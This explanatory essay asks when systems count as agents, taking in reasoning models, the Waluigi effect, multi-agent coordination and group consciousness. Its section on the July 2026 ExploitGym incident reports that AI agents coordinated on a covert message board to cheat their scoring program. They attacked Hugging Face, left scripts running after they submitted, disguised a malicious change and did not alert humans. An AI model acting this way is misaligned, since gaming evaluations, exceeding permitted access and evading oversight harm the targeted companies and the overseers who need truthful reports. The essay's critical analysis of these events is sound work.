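All three approaches allow several units at once. Blankets can contain blankets, and Krakauer and his colleagues explicitly allow individuals inside individuals, such as organelles inside cells. Kenton and colleagues get one answer for a thermostat alone and another for the thermostat together with its designers. So a system such as the bread company probably has no single correct unit. The white blood cell, the woman and the company can each be a unit, and asking which is the real one may be like asking for the real length of a coastline, when the measured length depends on the scale of the map.

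Most of the boundaries we could draw are bad ones, so the choice still isn't arbitrary. Half the woman's cells grouped with half the company's ovens would be badly screened from the other halves, and no change to the consequences of their actions would make them adapt as one. Once we have chosen the variables, the timescale and the test, the data can prove us wrong. In Rajpal's simulations, for example, groups of six species scored best at a mutation rate of 0.045, and a preference for groups could not have produced that result.

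We can also criticize a choice of frame if it hides something that matters to the question. We can treat the bread company as one agent to predict what it will charge after a bad harvest, but not to predict whether the bakers will strike, because that frame leaves out their separate interests. If two frames predict equally well, as they may for the woman and her stick, we can use either.

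## Is one language model already a group of agents?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. These chains often read like an argument. When researchers asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", its chain of thought included an objection that "deep-seated" would add an idea not in the original, and a remark that "cast" was weaker than "flung".

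In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of internal debate helps explain why reasoning models are more accurate than other language models. They cite Minsky's society of mind as a forerunner. If the voices in the debate are agents, one language model is already a composite agent. But the model might instead be a single agent that has learned to write dialogue.

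### Counting the voices

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller reasoning model, QwQ-32B. For comparison, they gave the same problems to DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which share the reasoning models' base models but were trained to follow instructions rather than to reason at length. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check every chain of thought for signs of conversation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each sign appeared in the reasoning models' chains after adjusting for length.

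| Sign of conversation | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +35 | +46 |
| Shifting to another perspective | +21 | +38 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19 | +34 |

In QwQ-32B, open conflict between perspectives was also 29 points more common. DeepSeek-R1 showed more of these behaviours on hard problems, such as graduate-level science, than on simple logic.

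Gemini also estimated how many perspectives each chain contained and what their personalities were. It found seven in the chain about hatred and fire, including an inventive one and a fussy one that tried to preserve the original meaning. To check these estimates, the researchers gave Gemini 1,196 transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimate of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number. Gemini matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

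So Gemini can tell different people apart, but we don't know whether it would find only one perspective in the notes of one person who keeps changing her mind. The woman at the bread company might write, "Buy the flour now. Wait, that can't be right, the store is full. What about half? Half would fit." By the researchers' definitions, this contains a question with its answer, a shift of perspective and a conflict. "Wait, that can't be right" is one of their own examples of conflict. Researchers could check this by having Gemini count the voices in rough notes by people who worked alone.

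### Turning up surprise

Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation improves reasoning or merely accompanies it by altering a model while it was writing. They used a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into 32,768 simpler patterns, called features. One feature becomes active on words such as "Oh!" when a speaker expresses surprise or realises something. The researchers strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

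On 1,024 problems, strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the feature strengthened, the model more often wrote questions to itself, changed its approach, checked its results, and went back when a method failed.

This is good evidence that the feature affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that conversation does. When the researchers strengthened randomly chosen conversational features instead, accuracy was only about 4 percentage points higher than with randomly chosen features of other kinds. If conversation in general were responsible, the conversational features should have helped more. Some of them may have had little to do with conversation, though, since a feature only had to be more conversational than average to be included.

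The researchers estimated that a little over a fifth of the feature's effect came from making the model check its answers, backtrack and use similar habits. The rest could come from the exchange of perspectives or from something else the feature does.

### Rewarding only the right answer

Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions, to play Countdown. They rewarded it for correct answers and, to a small extent, for using the right format, but never for dialogue. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts between perspectives became more common in its work as it improved. By step 120, Gemini identified two personas in the work that referred to themselves as "we".

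Reconciliation between the two personas hardly increased during training, and the researchers suggest that the different approaches were competing instead of combining. Shifts of perspective became less common after about step 160, when the model had become competent enough to reach an answer with fewer of them.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on either dialogues or monologues that correctly solved the same problems, then rewarded the models for correct answers. After 40 steps of rewards, Qwen models that started with dialogues were right about 38% of the time, compared with 28% for those that started with monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. Starting with Countdown dialogues also helped models learn to spot false political headlines, a task that wasn't in the dialogues.

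This shows that dialogue can be a good format to learn from. But a written debate naturally contains more doubts and corrections than a confident solution, and these might explain the benefit instead. To separate the two explanations, the monologues would need to contain as many corrections as the dialogues. The version of Qwen without any worked examples also eventually caught up with the one that had started with dialogues.

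In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), some of the same researchers claim that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models. The experiments don't support a claim that strong. They changed how well small models did on simple tasks, but the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 could have other causes. The training that produced the dialogue may also have changed much else. The models are also old for the field. The study's version of DeepSeek-R1 dates from May 2025 and QwQ-32B from March 2025, and newer models may reason in a different style.

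### One writer or several?

Kim and colleagues leave open whether a chain of thought is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. They point out that, on some theories, human minds also develop by simulating conversations, which would make the distinction unclear even for people.

There are still good reasons to think that the voices aren't subagents. A voice in a chain of thought isn't a small piece of the model in the way that a white blood cell is a small piece of the woman. Every voice comes from the same network with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), much as one actor can play all the parts in a play, even characters who argue with each other.

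The voices don't have separate stakes either. In the training experiments, the reward depended on the final answer and changed the weights that all the voices share, so a voice that was right all along gained nothing over one that was wrong. The same was true of Hartl's simulated cells. It makes no sense to ask whether a voice would do better by leaving, so the voices can't have an agreement in the sense that matters for companies or colonies.

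Because the voices share weights, they are also likely to make the same mistakes, so adding more voices probably improves accuracy much less than adding independent voters does in Condorcet's jury theorem. The voices can still catch slips, as a person can by adding up a column of figures again from the bottom.

Ngo's test of situational awareness, as *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports it, is even harder to pass. Suppose researchers made a chain of thought ignore its cautious voice whenever that voice objected too often. If the voice began to save its objections for serious mistakes, and adapted in similar ways to other arrangements, it would look more like the bread company's sales department. Kim and colleagues didn't test for anything like this. Even a positive result wouldn't show whether the voice was acting strategically or the whole model was writing a character who did.

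### Luigi and Waluigi

Ngo has also worked with Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor on a mathematical theory of subagents inside neural networks, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a model and its subagents as probability distributions over outcomes, such as the possible next words. They combine the subagents by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies their distributions, each raised to a weight, and rescales the result to sum to one. This suits language models because their last step converts scores for the possible next words into probabilities in such a way that adding scores has the same effect as multiplying probabilities.

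Lee, Kondor and Ngo use the theory to explain the *Waluigi effect*, named after Luigi's hostile counterpart in Nintendo's games. After developers train a model to be helpful, for example, it can become easier to get hostile replies from it, often by asking it to play a role. Other people observed the effect, and the three researchers propose a mechanism for it but did not run experiments themselves.

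A small example shows how the mechanism works. Suppose a model combines three personas, and every reply is either kind or hostile. Give each persona a score, the natural logarithm of the odds that it would reply kindly. Luigi scores 4, Waluigi scores −4, and an indifferent persona scores 0. The model's score is the weighted average of theirs. If the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the score is

0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4

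and about 60% of replies are kind. Now raise Luigi's weight to 0.4, but require the model to behave as before. The score can return to 0.4 only if Waluigi's weight rises to 0.3, and the indifferent persona then has to give up 0.2 so that the weights still sum to 1. Strengthening Luigi has strengthened Waluigi too.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove a more general version. If the model's overall behaviour must change less than Luigi's extra weight alone would change it, another change has to offset at least part of that effect. That change doesn't have to involve Waluigi. Suppose the third persona is also friendly and scores 4. Weight can then move from that persona to Luigi without changing the model's score or Waluigi's weight.

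To exclude this possibility, they highlight a case in which Waluigi is the only opposing persona and none of the others loses weight. But that case can't arise under their assumptions. The weights must sum to 1, so if Luigi gains weight and no other persona loses any, Waluigi's weight must fall. The argument still works when the extra weight comes from indifferent personas, as in the example, so the result holds under narrower conditions than they suggest.

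The requirement that behaviour should hardly change also matters. Developers who train a model to be kind want its behaviour to change, although they often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the requirement, a weight of 0.1 in the example can move from the indifferent persona to Luigi. The score then rises to 0.8, about 69% of replies are kind, and Waluigi's weight stays at 0.2.

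Lee, Kondor and Ngo also compare two ways of making bad behaviour less likely. Developers can strengthen Luigi alone, or they can bring out Waluigi first and then suppress him. They prove that, in their model, the second method reduces bad behaviour more for the same small change in overall behaviour. This seems to be because it gives developers another direction in which to change the language model. Similarly, someone with a fire to her south-west gets ten steps further from it by walking ten steps north-east, but only about seven by walking ten steps due north.

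The proof covers only small changes and isn't evidence that the method works on real models. Bringing out a hostile persona could be dangerous, and later training might hide it without removing it. Lee, Kondor and Ngo present the theory as a baseline. They say its personas are names for components of a probability model, which need not correspond to any identifiable part of a network.

### Do a network's components gain by combining?

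Finding a way to divide a model into subagents doesn't show that it contains any. Under logarithmic pooling, we can split any distribution with no zero probabilities into as many different subagents as we like, much as we can write 12 as 3 × 4 or 2 × 6. A more informative test has to start with parts the network really has.

Ren, Lee and Kondor tried such a test in *When Do Transformer Components Compose?* on three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. All three are transformers, the design behind most current language models. The researchers divided each network's components into groups and calculated each group's welfare gap, which is how much higher or lower the group's expected welfare is, by its own measure, under the pooled distribution than under its own. A division passed if no group had lower expected welfare under the pooled distribution.

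Random divisions often passed in Llama, rarely in Pythia, and never in Gemma. The researchers then searched for divisions that would pass using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best divisions found so far. It found a passing division in every condition they tried with trained models except one.

Ren and colleagues checked whether the search succeeds almost everywhere just because it is good at finding coincidences. They scrambled the networks' parameters while keeping their overall spread the same. After that, neither random division nor the search produced divisions that passed the test. So the test detects something that comes from training, not from the network's design alone.

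Ren and colleagues leave open whether they measured subagents or only some more general way in which the parts fit together. The differences between models are a reason for caution. If passing the test meant having subagents, we would need to explain why random groups of components are so often subagents in Llama and never in Gemma. The test also does not show that a group of components pursues a goal or changes its behaviour to reach one. Passing resembles an agreement in that every group does at least as well in the pool as alone, but the "welfare" being compared is calculated from probabilities.

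So neither the components nor the voices fully qualify as smaller agents that make up the model. The components are parts of the model, but there is little sign that they have goals. The voices at least seem to want something, such as keeping "deep-seated" out of a sentence, but they aren't separate parts.

### The layers underneath

In Levin's account, bodies contain problem-solvers at every level, down to networks of molecules. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that current AI systems are built differently. He describes both bodies and AI systems as stacks of layers, in which each layer's behaviour provides the material for the next. Cells make up organs and organs make up an animal, while a language model runs on software that runs on a chip. An animal can adapt at every layer, but in most AI systems only the upper layers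 of software adapt, and the hardware stays fixed while the system is in use.

Bennett distinguishes between spreading out work and giving away control. A developer can run a model on thousands of chips without letting any of them decide anything. A chip removed from the system doesn't pursue any goals, whereas a cancer cell can stop responding to the body and still keep itself alive.

His main theorem, the *Law of the Stack*, concerns how much a lower layer leaves open. Each layer follows a policy, and Bennett calls a policy *weaker* if it is compatible with more further commitments. These commitments provide the vocabulary of the layer above. A vocabulary of *n* terms allows at most 2ⁿ combinations, so

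weakness of any successful policy above ≤ 2^(weakness of the policy below)

If the lower layer leaves three commitments open, a policy in the layer above can leave at most eight open. If the lower layer leaves five open, the limit rises to 32. Bennett concludes that a system can't become more adaptable at the top unless the layers below leave enough commitments open.

The theorem supports his comparison less directly than it seems to, because a layer can be fixed without being restrictive. A computer chip's basic instructions never change, but the chip can run any program that fits in its memory. If a layer leaves just 100 commitments open, the limit on the layer above is about 10³⁰, which may be too high to matter in practice.

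Bennett also argues that a changeable layer can waste less by adapting to the task. Engineers already use reconfigurable chips for this reason. By "intelligence" he means learning from few examples and with little energy. His evidence includes human brain cells in a dish that learned the video game Pong from much less experience than an AI system of the time. He limits his claim to today's usual designs, so it doesn't rule out future machines whose lower layers adapt too.

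In Bennett's account, parts can share a goal only if at least one policy is acceptable to all of them. Suppose the bread company's bakers can hand over bread between four and nine in the morning, and its drivers can collect it between eight and noon. They can meet at half past eight. If the managers close the bakery at seven, no time suits both groups, and the bakers may start selling bread on their own. Bennett calls this kind of breakdown "cancer-like", though only as an analogy. A language model's chip couldn't break away like the bakers, because it has no independent activity to return to.

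## When do many AI systems act as one agent?

The voices in a chain of thought all belong to one run of one model. Developers can also run many copies of a model at the same time, giving each copy its own task, its own record of what it has done, and tools such as a web browser. Engineers call each running copy an *AI agent*. These copies are better candidates for subagents than the voices are, because each can pursue a task alone, but they are hard to count.

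### What counts as one AI system?

Suppose the woman at the bread company asks an AI assistant to find cheaper flour. Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) lists several things she might be dealing with:

- this one conversation, which starts when she types and may never resume;
- the model's weights, which serve many other people at the same moment;
- the model family, which keeps its name and much of its character as the developer updates it;
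- the persona, which the same weights could exchange for a ruder one, and which a developer could probably recreate by training a different model;
- all of today's AI systems together, since their training is so similar.

We rarely have to ask whether a person is one agent, because her body, memories and motives go everywhere together. Kulveit thinks that plants are often a better comparison for AI systems. Pando, a grove in Utah, has about 47,000 aspen trunks that are genetically identical and grow from one root system. Each trunk looks like an individual, since felling one leaves the others standing, but by some estimates the grove is the largest single organism on Earth.

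The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), thinks that people talk to a *quasi-agent*, which behaves as if it had beliefs and desires. He thinks this quasi-agent is a virtual thing tied to a conversation thread. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the other candidates as the model, the hardware that runs it and a virtual instance of it. The hardware is a poor choice because different machines may produce successive replies in the same conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which is one cart to the customer even though computers around the world maintain it. There is also a case for the persona, because knowing it often lets us predict the next reply, and it can continue when a different copy of the model takes over.

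Whether we count threads or weights matters when an AI is copied. Suppose the assistant works on the flour problem until noon, and the company then copies it along with its conversation. One copy negotiates with a mill while the other checks the stock. Counting threads gives one agent in the morning and two in the afternoon, each with the same memory of the morning, while counting weights gives one agent all day. The choice may affect whether the second copy has done anything wrong if the first signs a bad contract. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, points out that AI systems can split, merge and swarm, and that a "single" agent today is often several instances of several models.

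Applying theories of bargaining and voting also requires knowing who the members are. In the random ballot that Ngo favours for disagreements about values, two agents with different favourites each have a 50% chance of winning. If one of them makes eight copies of itself and all nine vote, its favourite has a 90% chance of winning. Giving one vote to each set of weights prevents this, but then copies that have learned different things in different jobs have to share a vote.

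Kulveit raises the same problem for safety schemes that set AI systems against one another. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is difficult because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about what the left will do. Two copies of a model may be similarly poor opponents. They could also coordinate without communicating, if each predicts that the other will reason as it does and acts on that prediction.

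### Guessing numbers without talking

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether agents that can't communicate can still become more than a collection of individuals. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents then learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's numbers or know how many others are playing.

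Identical agents do badly at this game. Suppose the target is 437 and there are ten agents. If they all guess 43, the total is 430, and if they all guess 44, it is 440, so they can alternate between the two forever. They could hit the target if seven guessed 44 and three guessed 43. Groups of people solve the game by settling into different roles.

In 7,150 trial games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each additional group member cut the odds of success by about 8%. For the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten agents under each of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, age, occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

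To look for synergy, Riedl asked whether the group's state predicts its own future better than the members' guesses do separately:

*S* = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − [*I*(*X*₁; *V*′) + … + *I*(*X*₁₀; *V*′)]

*V* is the group's present error, *V*′ is its error in the next round, and each *X* is one agent's guess compared with an equal share of the target. *I* is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. If the group's present error gives 0.5 bits about the next error, and each of ten agents' guesses gives 0.03 bits, *S* is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A positive score suggests synergy. But if several agents' guesses give the same information, the formula subtracts it several times, so a group with some synergy can still score below zero.

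Short games can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data. One kind of shuffle swapped guesses between agents, which removed any lasting roles. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept the agent's own habits but removed any coordination between agents.

Only about 3.5% of the games scored significantly higher than the shuffled data at the usual 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from combining the games, which gave a highly significant result. That can happen if many games show a slight effect in the same direction, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on the statistical method. After a correction for bias, the scores were above zero in all three conditions, but the evidence was weakest in the groups that thought about others (*p* = 0.02), so this kind of synergy isn't the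 same as good teamwork.

Riedl also measured how well the guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error, and this separated the conditions much more clearly. After the bias correction, the result was about zero for groups with only the rules and for groups with personas, but clearly positive for groups that also thought about others. Those groups had become steadier and more predictable. However, the guesses of three agents predicted the error no better than those of the best two, so the agents seem to have aligned with the group's total without forming more complicated arrangements.

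Giving the agents personas made them differ more consistently, and telling them to think about the others increased the differences further. One agent, for example, wrote that its experience of corralling cattle favoured starting near the middle. Yet groups in the three conditions didn't differ significantly in how often they won. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success alone, but groups with both did better. Riedl connects this with research on human teams, which need members who contribute different things towards the same goal. The finding rests on one statistical interaction in one game, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

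Riedl doesn't claim that the groups outperformed single agents, and they could hardly do so in this game, because its difficulty comes from having to play as a group. An agent choosing the total alone would find any number from 1 to 100 in at most seven guesses by halving the range each time. We can also learn little about group agency from the results, because every agent already had the goal of hitting the target, and Riedl warns that synergy occurs in much simpler systems and isn't a sign of sophisticated thought.

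### When is a team worth having?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a paper from December 2025, compared single agents with several kinds of team on practical tasks. Teams with a coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent at financial analysis. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Mistakes spread most in teams whose members worked independently and never checked one another's work.

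The type of task matters because the steps of some tasks depend on each other. Ten agents can read ten mills' price lists at once and send the results to an eleventh. But if twenty agents each carry out one step of a production plan, each agent after the first has to understand what the previous one did. If each of the nineteen handovers fails 2% of the time, all of them succeed only 68% of the time. A single agent that keeps track of the whole plan avoids this problem.

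Teams also helped less where a single agent already did well, so there may be less reason to divide up ordinary tasks as models improve. Teams should remain useful for work that is too large for one agent or that one agent can't do at all.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents organised itself without anyone's permission. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method. While looking for ways to cheat, some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software and began leaving messages there.

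The best account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used AI to help them read the message board and about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. One agent started the main board on 8 July by asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

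The agents wanted a general way to fool the program that would score their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about that program there.

One agent did much of the organising. About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer found that it had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and let it take over. The newcomer divided the work into several lines of research and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

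The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, the owner of an important file stopped replying after the file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy, but the rules let only the owner replace it. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

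Other attempts at coordination went much worse. One agent invited vetoes on a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. Another found that somebody had changed its work despite a request to hold off. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

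Some agents risked their own tasks to help the rest. An agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't watch the scoring program. Some left behind scripts to report to the board after they stopped. These scripts didn't benefit the agents that left them, and a faulty one could make its agent fail the task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One of the more successful volunteers had technical help from half a dozen others, and its final message revealed part of the command that starts the scoring program. But the agent that first proposed these scripts deleted its own a few minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its task was too high.

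### Did the group have a mind of its own?

The board comes closer to List and Pettit's conditions than a crowd or a market does. Many agents worked towards one aim, relied on shared findings, and changed their plans as the findings changed. They also shared a false belief that shaped nearly everything they did. They concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by a forbidden method. OpenAI had no such check. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers and could have passed by submitting them, but they spent days trying to get around the check they imagined.

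A group can hold a false belief and still be an agent, but the board also had no settled way of forming beliefs. A court has a procedure for turning three judges' opinions into one ruling. On the board, any agent could announce a conclusion, and each of the others decided whether to follow it. One agent predicted from very little data when a wave of computer restarts would come and persuaded others to hurry, but the wave didn't arrive. Smaller teams with owners, deadlines and vetoes probably meet the conditions for being an agent better than the whole board does.

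The agents also seem to make joint commitments, in Gilbert's sense, at times. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, and then tried to delay the experiment. Another replied, "please honor commit", much as Sue tells Jack to slow down. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it decided to keep its word. If the rebuke changed what the agent did, the commitment had at least part of its usual effect, even if, as a sceptic could say, the agents were imitating teams in the human writing they had learned from.

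Dennett's test gives a mixed result. METR used AI to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, which most of them could have wanted just for their own tasks. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. We can therefore predict most of the joining from individual aims, as with people leaving a stadium. Those aims explain the sacrifices less well, although many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose.

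This also shows a weakness in judging an agreement by what its members think they gain. A disqualified volunteer thought it did no worse by helping, but only because it feared a check that didn't exist. In fact, it still had a good chance of passing.

The causal test is whether the group would act differently if its actions had different effects. The board did respond to such changes. When one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. But hundreds of agents could each have decided separately to join. Replacing the members and seeing whether the organisation continued would be a better test. Something like this happened early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven of the main coordinators identified in METR's analysis of the attack. Another agent was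 coordinating work the next day, though activity had fallen sharply. Because so many ordinary members stopped at the same time, we can't tell how much the organisation depended on its coordinators.

Nobody ran the same agents without a message board for comparison, so the board's effect is uncertain. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but the agents never found the general cheat they wanted during the period studied. Some of their coordination may have distracted them. METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warns that the model's readings may have made the group look better coordinated than it was.

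It is also unclear how the agents came to cooperate. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and OpenAI trained the research model while an earlier, unintended message board existed. Training may therefore have favoured agents that used such boards. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. If training did encourage cooperation, what looks like an agreement among 1,200 agents may be more a result of selection during training, much as the cells of snowflake yeast help one another without having agreed to.

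### Is it only one model, many times over?

A simpler description is that one model ran a thousand times and did much the same thing each time. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, and suggests that they shared context because they were copies with similar tasks. They also made the same mistake, as copies tend to. On this view, the agents' similar behavior doesn't show that they formed a group.

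But the copies sent one another assignments. They also had different information, budgets and roles, and they sometimes disagreed. When one asked for permission to email a researcher about access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first gave it up. At least one agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out. Copies can also form a larger agent. The cells of a body are nearly all genetic copies, and biologists regard that as a reason why they cooperate so well. But because these agents were copies, the board isn't good evidence about how different kinds of AI system would behave together.

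In his paper on group agency and AI, List avoids much of the counting problem by asking how to treat such systems. He thinks AI systems raise similar questions about responsibility to companies, because both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives. He suggests allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if developers build them to act as moral agents, or if someone has accepted liability for what they do. This approach works best where there is a definite system to approve. A company has founders and a registration date, but nobody set out to create the message board, and its members changed by the hour. Lawmakers might need to create the unit themselves, for example by requiring agents to act under a registered identity that an authority can penalise.

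In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas predict that groups of agents will become the normal form of advanced AI. They expect agents to copy themselves, give the copies parts of a problem, and combine the results, and each copy could do the same. The three writers think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language and bureaucracy. For example, a Sumerian clerk who recorded grain didn't need to understand the economy his records helped to run.

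In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "collective superintelligence" for the possibility that a group could be far more intelligent than any of its members. Results so far give this idea only limited support. Teams do well on work that they can divide, but adding agents to Riedl's game made success less likely, and adding them to step-by-step planning made the results worse. Better organisation might overcome this, as it has for people, who can together build an airliner that none of them could build alone.

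Developers now shape a model largely by having people rate its answers. Evans and his co-authors compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose governing such groups through *institutional alignment*, in which agents fill defined roles that limit one another's power. A court works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever they are. Similarly, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination.

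The message board is a problem for this proposal because it had institutions. Owners, vetoes and signatures made the group better at something its members often recognised as outside their task. Institutions help only if they serve the right purpose and someone outside the group can enforce them.

It also matters who fills the roles, because auditors that are copies of one model may all make the same mistakes, and then the extra auditors add nothing. METR encountered a version of this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to review agents that included copies of the same model. One reviewer failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change as a routine one. METR asked a second reviewer to look again, and that reviewer suggested that the behaviour was perhaps less worrying because the board had approved it.

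### Safe one by one, unsafe together

A group of agents can do harm even if every member obeys its rules. Suppose the bread company lets an AI agent spend up to £500 without approval. The agent makes forty copies of itself to deal with forty mills, and each copy orders £480 worth of flour. Every order is within the limit, so checking each copy separately would find nothing wrong, but the company has spent £19,200 on flour it can't store. The company needs a limit on total spending, and has to decide which copies count towards it.

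The agents in the July incident were unsafe even individually, since many of them knowingly broke their rules. But examining them one at a time would still have missed much of their behavior. The experiments that continued after an agent had stopped were possible only because other agents could receive the results, so an agent tested alone would have had no reason to try such an experiment.

Responsibility also became diluted among the agents. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. One reasoned that its task didn't include reporting exposed passwords. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as an authority.

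The people in charge also had trouble seeing the group. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the software store as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After a more serious breach in early July, OpenAI removed the shared password and closed the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders handling incidents didn't yet understand how important the messages were. The company restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

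## Can a conscious mind have conscious minds as parts?

A company can have goals, beliefs and plans without feeling anything. Philosophers call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, a phrase Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974 by asking what it is like to be a bat. By this definition, the woman at the bread company is conscious when she burns her tongue on her tea, and the cup presumably is not.

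List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, calls this kind of consciousness "experience" and distinguishes it from awareness. An agent is aware of a fact if it has the information and can report it and act on it. Groups can be aware in this sense. He thinks his university even sleeps, since during vacations its offices close, its email servers send automatic replies, and only an emergency such as a scandal wakes it. None of this shows that the university has experiences.

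Even if the bread company is an agent, the only experiences in it might be those of its staff. The *anti-nesting principle* holds that no conscious being can have another conscious being as a part, so it rules out the company having experiences of its own as well.

### The case for a conscious country

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that many of his colleagues are committed to group consciousness without noticing it. Materialists think that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. Schwitzgebel says that they should also accept the following:

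- Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require much intelligence.
- Aliens that behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if they had no neurons.
- A conscious being could have gaps between its parts, or parts that are animals themselves.
- The United States has the features that materialists usually think make brains conscious.

He supports the third claim with two imaginary species. One of them, the supersquids, have a thousand tentacles that contain most of their brain, and nerves that carry light. They can detach their tentacles and send them across the sea while the pieces keep exchanging signals, so each squid goes on thinking as one animal. They also write philosophy about their own experiences. If we would call them conscious with their tentacles attached, it seems arbitrary to deny that they are conscious when the tentacles are detached.

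Schwitzgebel imagines creatures called antheads, which look like woolly mammoths and behave much like people, though they think about ten times more slowly. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. The antheads enjoy Shakespeare's plays, though none of the insects knows anything about Shakespeare. Schwitzgebel thinks a materialist should call the antheads conscious, whether or not the insects are conscious too.

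To compare the United States with a brain, he begins with the amount of information its parts exchange. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and an eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. Much of what people see is the work of other people. If one three-hundredth of this stimulation counts as communication between people, the total is

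3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴

which matches the brain. The fraction is a guess, and a man looking at a wall is hardly in communication with the bricklayer. Schwitzgebel doesn't rest much on the figure, since a mouse manages with fewer than 10⁸ neurons, and he accepts that a huge download wouldn't be conscious however many bits it moved.

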